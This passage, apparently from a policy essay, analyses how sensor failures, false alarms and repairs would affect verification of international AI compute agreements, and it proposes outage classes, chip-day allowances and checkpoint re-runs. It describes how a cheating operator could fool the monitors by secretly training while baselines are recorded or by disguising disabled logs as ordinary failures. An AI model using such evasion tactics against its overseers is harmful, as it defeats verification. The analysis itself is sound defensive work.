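| *The Ghost in the Datacenter* | Cluster of 3,000 GPUs | At best one failure every 56.6 hours | 410 |
| *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, on Alibaba | Links from servers to switches | 0.057% a month | 55, with one link per GPU |
| *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, on Alibaba | Switches that connect the servers | 0.051% a month | Fewer than one, with 100 switches |

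The first three rows roughly agree, but they count different things. The eight replacements in *DumpsterCluster* were five processors, two network cards and only one GPU. Another 50 incidents needed just a restart, which doesn't require opening a server. The 56.6-hour figure may include many such failures.

Newer chips may be less reliable. Nvidia's H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. But memory is a small part of the problem. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on a large American system and found GPU memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware.

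Operators also take servers out of use when they only suspect a fault. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers 504 GPUs over 55 days, describes withdrawals for confirmed faults, poor performance and precaution. Technicians may therefore open more servers than the number of defects suggests. The table omits power supplies and cooling because public failure rates for them in AI data centres are hard to find, but repairs to that equipment would add to the total.

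At 500 repairs a year, repairs would cause more alerts than the 200 false alarms assumed earlier. Requiring two sensors to agree would not reduce these alerts, because both would correctly detect that someone had opened the server. Repairs would make the sensors agree about 500 times a year, and only about one agreement in 62,000 would indicate a real violation, a worse ratio than for single sensors without repairs.

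The operator could declare each repair in advance, as operators of enrichment plants declare cylinder movements. If it declared 99% of repairs correctly, the rest would still cause five unexplained agreements a year. The two from other shared causes would bring the total to about seven, few enough to inspect. Inspectors would still need to check declared repairs, because the operator could use one to hide the removal of a working chip. They would also have to keep track of spare chips. Cui projected that operators would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures, which at this site would mean 400 to 1,600 additional GPUs.

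Repairs could also disrupt power monitoring. Technicians often run a demanding test program on a repaired server, which could set off an alarm. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. A replacement GPU might need a new recording of its normal power use. Kimpson tested only one GPU, so it is unknown how well a recording from one chip works for another.

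### Changing the assumptions

The number of sensors, the violation rate, the detection rate and the share of false alarms with a common cause are all guesses. The false-alarm rate is also a guess, and the only measurement suggests it is much too low. The 150-month MTBF comes from nuclear plants, and only the repair rates come from AI clusters. The table below changes one guess at a time and leaves out repairs.

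| Assumption changed | Single alerts that are real | False agreements a year | Agreements that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 22,000 | 2.2 | 1 in 275 |
| Violation chance 30% a year instead of 1% | 1 in 740 | 2.2 | 1 in 10 |
| Detection 50% instead of 90% | 1 in 40,000 | 2.2 | 1 in 890 |
| One false alarm per sensor every 50 years instead of five | 1 in 2,200 | 0.2 | 1 in 26 |
| Shared causes 0.1% instead of 1% | 1 in 22,000 | 0.4 | 1 in 53 |
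| Shared causes 10% instead of 1% | 1 in 22,000 | 20 | 1 in 2,500 |

In every row, almost all single alerts are false. Even if a violation were certain every year, only about one alert in 220 would be real. The results for pairs vary much more, from one real agreement in ten, which would justify an immediate inspection, to one in 2,500, which probably would not.

The assumption that a violation sets off only one sensor matters even more. It fits the theft of a few chips, but a large hidden training run would use many servers at once. If it used 100 monitored servers, about 90 sensors would give alerts. Five or more of the 1,000 sensors would give false alarms on the same day by chance only about once in ten years. Inspectors could therefore recognise a large violation by the number of alerts, if they could rule out a power cut or another fault affecting the whole site.

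The 90% detection rate could also be a large overestimate without anyone noticing. Kimpson tested what would happen if an operator secretly ran training while the verifier was recording normal work to set the alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings cut detection of one type of hidden training from 100% to zero. The monitor also flagged declared work less often, so an inspector who judged it by its false alarms would have thought it had improved.

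## Designing compute verification that survives sensor failures

An agreement that relied on thousands of sensors would need rules for when some of them fail. Two of the most detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements discuss cheating at length but broken equipment only briefly.

### What the proposals assume about failures

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each AI chip occasionally save a copy of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in its memory. The chip would compute a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. Inspectors would later read the hashes on a random sample of chips and ask the operator for the training records that explain them.

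Shavit allowed for honest failures in two places. First, the test of a training record need only accept a genuine record with high probability. Shavit did not set an error rate, but if the test wrongly rejected 1% of genuine records and inspectors checked 100 a year, about one honest record a year would look forged. Second, if an owner loses or destroys many chips, the verifier (the party that checks compliance) can open an investigation. But Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect assumes that no log ever fails.

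Random sensor failures would only slightly increase the number of inspections needed. Suppose the limit on a training run is about 10^25 operations. Shavit calculates that a verifier would have to inspect about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching an owner of 100,000 chips who trained a model with twice that many operations. If 10% of the logs were unreadable at random, the verifier would have to inspect about 860 chips.

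In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They assessed how often each mechanism would raise false alarms, but their account of the sensors includes no failure rate.

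The false alarm that Baker and colleagues discuss most comes from inefficiency. In compute accounting, the verifier adds up the chip-hours a site had available and checks how many the declared work explains. If the verifier assumes that operators reach 50% of a chip's theoretical speed and an honest operator reaches only 30%, the declared work explains 60% of the chip-hours and the rest appear to have gone to undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest using realistic efficiency estimates and helping operators improve their efficiency.

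A third family of designs, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version with a secure enclosure. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart), such an enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. At a site with 80,000 chips, an average of one false tamper signal per chip every century would destroy 800 chips a year, worth $24 million at $30,000 each. The IAEA's electronic seals also erase their keys in extreme cold to guard against tampering, but a seal is much cheaper to replace.

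### Whether the chips should stop when monitoring does

Designers must choose what the chips do when the verifier can no longer monitor them. In one version of Shavit's scheme, a chip that saves a copy sends the hash to a central server and cannot resume work until the server replies. Each chip saves a copy about once every ten days, so in a training run on 10,000 chips, one would do so every 86 seconds on average. Chips in a large run work in step, so if the link to the server failed, the whole run would probably stop within minutes.

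A day's stop at an 80,000-chip site would cost about $3.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate. Shavit's other version avoids this by keeping the hashes in the chip's memory until an inspector reads them, but the verifier then learns of a violation later.

A chip would slow itself down unless it regularly received a signed licence. The length of the licence is a compromise between tolerating lost contact and stopping a cheating operator quickly. If licences lasted 30 days and the verifier renewed them weekly, a site could lose contact for 23 days without its chips slowing down. But a verifier who caught an operator cheating would also have to wait at least 23 days for the last licence to expire.

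Some limits work without sensors. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that the links are fast enough for answering users' requests but too slow for a large training run. This limit would still hold if every sensor failed, as long as nobody changed the cables. Similarly, radiation protected the fuel at Fukushima Daiichi while the cameras were off. However, the operator could not use those chips for large training runs, even permitted ones.

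### Measuring an outage in chip-days

At a spent fuel store, a gap in the record matters if it is longer than the time needed to remove a cask. In a data centre, the equivalent measure is the number of unwatched chips multiplied by the time they went unwatched. One Nvidia H100 chip would take 115,000 days to complete a run of about 10^25 operations, according to Shavit's figures. The table shows how long different groups of chips would take.

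| Unwatched chips | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|
| One server (8 chips) | 39 years |
| One hall (4,096 chips) | 28 days |
| Whole site (80,000 chips) | 35 hours |

These times assume the chips run at full theoretical speed. The times would double at half speed and would be shorter with newer chips.

An agreement could therefore give each site a yearly allowance of unwatched chip-days. If the allowance were a tenth of the run limit, or 11,500 chip-days, a site-wide blackout would use it up in about three and a half hours. Failures of single sensors could also use it up if repairs were slow. The 800 failures a year estimated earlier, each leaving one server unwatched, would add up to 6,400 chip-days if repairs took one day, and to 64,000, more than five times the allowance, if they took ten.

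### What replaces re-verification

After an outage, inspectors can recount the chips to check that none are missing, just as they recount fuel in a pond. They can check what the chips did only if the operator saved evidence during the work, because a finished computation leaves nothing to count. Its product may be a file, which someone can copy without leaving a trace.

For training, the evidence is a series of checkpoints, complete copies of the model saved at intervals. The operator also keeps the training data and settings. Shavit adapts a method by Jia and colleagues, who devised it to prove who had trained a model. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, starts from the earlier one and repeats the training up to the later one. The record passes if

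‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the saved later checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's result, and the left side measures the distance between them. Two honest runs differ slightly because of hardware noise, so the tolerance ε cannot be zero. A tight tolerance would lead to false accusations, and a loose one would leave room for forgery. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which the noise was small compared with the signs of forgery.

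The harder problem is an operator who invents a record that passes the test. Shavit suggests that operators hash their training data and settings before they start, so that they cannot rewrite the history afterwards. This does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it learns, because those data cannot be hashed in advance. No one had proved a protocol of this kind secure when Shavit wrote, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still expected new attacks to be possible.

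Inference is easier to repeat exactly. The operator would record the random numbers the model used, repeat whole batches of requests together, and use integer arithmetic, which avoids the rounding differences of floating-point arithmetic. Memory errors from faulty hardware would be rare. The two studies Baker and colleagues cite found at most about 30 per billion hours of operation, which would be at most about 21 a year across 80,000 chips. But the studies date from 2011 and 2015, before current AI chips.

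Users' requests are often private, so Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records of them for perhaps only a few days if the verifier finds no discrepancies. But if a broken link hid an outage for two weeks, the records needed to check it would be gone. The agreement should require operators to keep records for longer than a fault could go unnoticed, and to stop deleting them whenever monitoring fails.

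Storing the checkpoints would cost little. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes, or 6 with the extra values that training software commonly needs to resume. Hourly checkpoints for a month would take up about 4,300 terabytes, and solid-state drives to hold them would cost about $190,000 at consumer prices. If 10,000 chips did the training at $2 an hour each, the drives would cost 1.3% as much as the computing, or about 0.1% if the operator reused them for a year. Shavit thought that operators would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than 20%.

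Repeating the work is a bigger obstacle because the verifier needs a cluster that both sides trust. The operator must be sure the cluster cannot leak the model, and the verifier must be sure nobody has rigged it. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Even a successful re-run shows only that the declared work was done. To show that nothing else was running, the verifier still needs compute accounting.

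If the operator kept no records, the verifier could use electricity bills, staff interviews and a count of the chips, but none of these would show which model the chips had trained. The result would be incomplete, like the fuel count at Karachi, where inspectors could not look for bundles that Pakistan had never declared.

### Making the equipment fail separately

If each of the three technical layers were out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down at once for about 32 seconds a year. But if maintenance on a shared network switch stopped all three for an hour every month, they would be down together for 12 hours a year.

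Layers can also agree on a wrong answer. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs that checked each other's counts in a satellite catalogue. They used different languages and data structures and agreed on seven published figures, but three were wrong, one by a factor of more than four, because both programs relied on the same misreading of the source's status codes. In a data centre, power sensors and network taps could share a faulty list of chips or a manufacturer's false figure for chip speed. The remedy for the satellite catalogue was to list every shared definition and check each against the original source, though the first attempt missed two codes.

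Sensors that monitor chips need a different power arrangement from cameras at nuclear plants. Nuclear fuel remains in place when the power is off, so a camera must keep running on its own supply. Chips can't compute without power, so a blackout that stops both the chips and their sensors hides no computation. The dangerous fault is one that stops only the sensors, so each sensor should draw power from the same cable as its server, with a battery as backup. The battery would also let the sensor record that the server had lost power. Inspectors would still need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, as Baker and colleagues point out.

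Each sensor also needs its own memory, with a second copy of the data in another building. If 10,000 sensors took 1,000 readings a second at four bytes each, 100 days of data would fill about 350 terabytes, or some $16,000 worth of drives.

Operators have reason to fear any outgoing signal, even a signed health report. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators physically limit how much the devices can send. If each of the 10,000 sensors sent a 100-byte report once a day, the total would be one megabyte a day, and smuggling out a 2-terabyte model at that rate would take about 5,500 years. A secret algorithm might fit into a few kilobytes, though, so the operator would want every report to have a fixed format that its staff could inspect.

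Field trials would be quicker than at the IAEA because one data centre could test many identical sensors at once. A thousand sensors running for a month without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the mean time between failures was above about 330 months. A month at one site would probably include about 40 repairs, enough for a first test of the repair rules, but it would not show the effects of summer heat or ageing.

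Following those rules would take one person from each side. At the repair rate estimated earlier, a site with 10,000 servers would have about 5,000 repairs a year, or 14 a day. An inspector and a technician could check the seal together, replace the part, and put the old one in a locked store. To have an inspector available day and night, the verifier would need about five per site. Fifty such sites would need 250 inspectors, close to the 280 that Shavit gives for the IAEA in 2021.

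The site would also need spare sensors that both sides had already approved. With about 67 failures a month, a stock of 90 would last until the next monthly delivery 99 times out of 100. Either side might suspect the other of tampering with the spares, so each could take apart a random sample before the rest were used.

### Classes of outage and who rules on them

Baker and colleagues list responses to unclear evidence in order of severity. A verifier could ask for clarification, investigate one facility, demand more intrusive checks, or require the operator to shut down some or all of its clusters. They give no deadlines, but the allowance in chip-days can be used to estimate some, as shown here for the 80,000-chip site.

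| What fails | Time limit | If the limit passes | What closes the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data link only | 50 days, half the storage | An inspector collects the data | The complete signed record |
| One kind of sensor | 3 days | Treat as a loss of all sensors | The record from another layer |
| All sensors in a hall of 4,096 chips | 24 hours | Power off the hall | Re-runs of sampled work |
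| All sensors at the site | 3 hours | Power off the site | Re-runs and a chip count |

As an illustration, 24 hours without sensors in one hall would use 36% of the yearly allowance, and three hours across the whole site would use 87%.

Someone also has to decide which class an outage belongs to. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control have found permanent consultative commissions useful for resolving ambiguities. A technical body with members from both sides and from neutral countries could classify outages, though Baker and colleagues warn that third parties may take longer to set up and lack the intelligence services of major states.

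The verification body should rule separately on why the equipment failed and on whether other evidence fills the gap. It should close a case only when other evidence does, because even an innocent failure leaves data missing. It should also publish failure rates for each type of sensor, to provide the comparison that was missing at Karachi.

### One outage, hour by hour

Suppose a faulty software update crashes every power sensor and network tap in a hall of 4,096 chips that is training a declared model. A door camera and a meter on the hall's main power cable, both from another manufacturer, keep working.

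**02:00.** The sensors send their last signed health reports and stop. The chips keep running.

At 02:30, three reports in a row are missing, so the system alerts the operator and the verifier. The outage counts from 02:00, when the last reports arrived.

At 03:00, the operator declares which training run is using the hall, sends a hash of the latest checkpoint, and stops deleting records. No equipment may leave, and the door camera shows that none has.

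At 04:00, a remote restart fails. Three pairs, each with an inspector and a technician, install the 90 spare sensors on randomly chosen servers. By 06:00, the sensors monitor about a sixth of the hall. Because the chips work in step, the readings should all show the same rhythm, and a different rhythm would be a warning.

**11:00.** The pairs have reloaded the old software on the remaining sensors. The hall went nine hours without full monitoring, which counts as 1,536 chip-days, or 1.3% of the run limit. If the work had lasted past 02:00 the next day, the operator would have had to power off the hall.

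The operator saved a checkpoint every half hour, which divides the gap into 18 segments. Over the next two days, the verifier picks four at random and repeats them on a trusted cluster of 256 chips, which takes 32 hours and costs about $16,000. If the operator had forged half the segments, the verifier would have a 96% chance of picking at least one forged segment. If it had forged only one, the chance would be 22%, but one segment is only 85 chip-days of work.

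On day four, the re-runs match. The declared work explains 90% of the chip-hours, which leaves about 150 chip-days unexplained, probably because of ordinary inefficiency. The technical body rules that the update caused the failure and that the records fill the gap. It bans updating two layers on the same day. The 150 chip-days stay on the site's record as unexplained.

If the operator had kept no checkpoints, all 1,536 chip-days would have stayed on the account. Seven more such outages that year would have pushed the total over the allowance.

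### The danger of excusing too many failures

A cheating owner would try to make every gap in the logs look like a fault. An owner of 100,000 chips who continued past Shavit's limit could do the extra month of training on about 3,800 of them, less than 4%. If the agreement accepted unreadable logs on 4% of chips as normal wear, the owner could disable the logs on those chips, and no number of inspections would catch the run.

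Inspectors could still notice a rise in the failure rate. If 1% of logs fail by accident, a month's 63 inspections would find 0.6 unreadable logs on average. If the owner had also disabled the logs on those 3,800 chips, they would find about three. A verifier who investigated whenever a month turned up three or more unreadable logs would catch this owner in nearly 60% of months and investigate an honest owner about once in three years. The rule works only if the accidental failure rate is known, which is another reason to publish it.

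The allowance should apply to a whole country, because ten sites that each used a tenth of the run limit could together complete a full run. Shavit raises a similar problem, in which several companies each contribute a small share of their chips to one run. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or a chance of a penalty, to deter operators from combining many unclear violations into a serious one. Counting unmonitored chip-days against the allowance, whatever their cause, would have a similar effect, because an operator would gain nothing from a good excuse.

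Strict rules could also cost an honest operator with an unreliable supplier millions of dollars in forced stops, and lead it to press its government to leave the agreement. Shavit notes that the history of arms control suggests very strict verification can make compliance less likely. Re-runs help with both problems because they let an honest operator clear itself of suspicion without asking anyone to trust its explanation.

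### The dispute over feasibility

Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually become confident in verification, because a full version of each layer could work alone and the layers would reinforce one another. But they write that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, if governments accept inspections where technology is missing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics to make its conclusions more robust, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed.

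According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. That is a strong argument against rules on how a model will behave, but a weaker one against limits on computing, because inspectors can measure chips and electricity.

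False alarms probably would not prevent the detection of large training runs, since a hidden run of 115,000 chip-days would set off many sensors or last a long time. This argument is much weaker for small violations. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors leave wide margins of error, and that the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that a scheme suitable for road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing those secrets. Secrecy matters most in an outage like the one above, when an operator without a trusted cluster would have to choose between showing its model to a rival and leaving the gap unexplained. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security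 Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat international trust in the devices as a precondition for using them.

Operating cost looks manageable for a few dozen large sites but not for thousands of small ones. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspections are possible today but take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Small sites are also hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that one classifier for spotting data centres missed four sites, the largest at 3.2 megawatts. By a rough estimate, a site that size could power 2,300 H100 chips, which would need about 50 days for a run at the limit. Extra sensors at declared sites would not help, because a cheat will choose whichever route is least monitored. Baker and colleagues would therefore track chips from the factory onwards, though that record could also have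 gaps.
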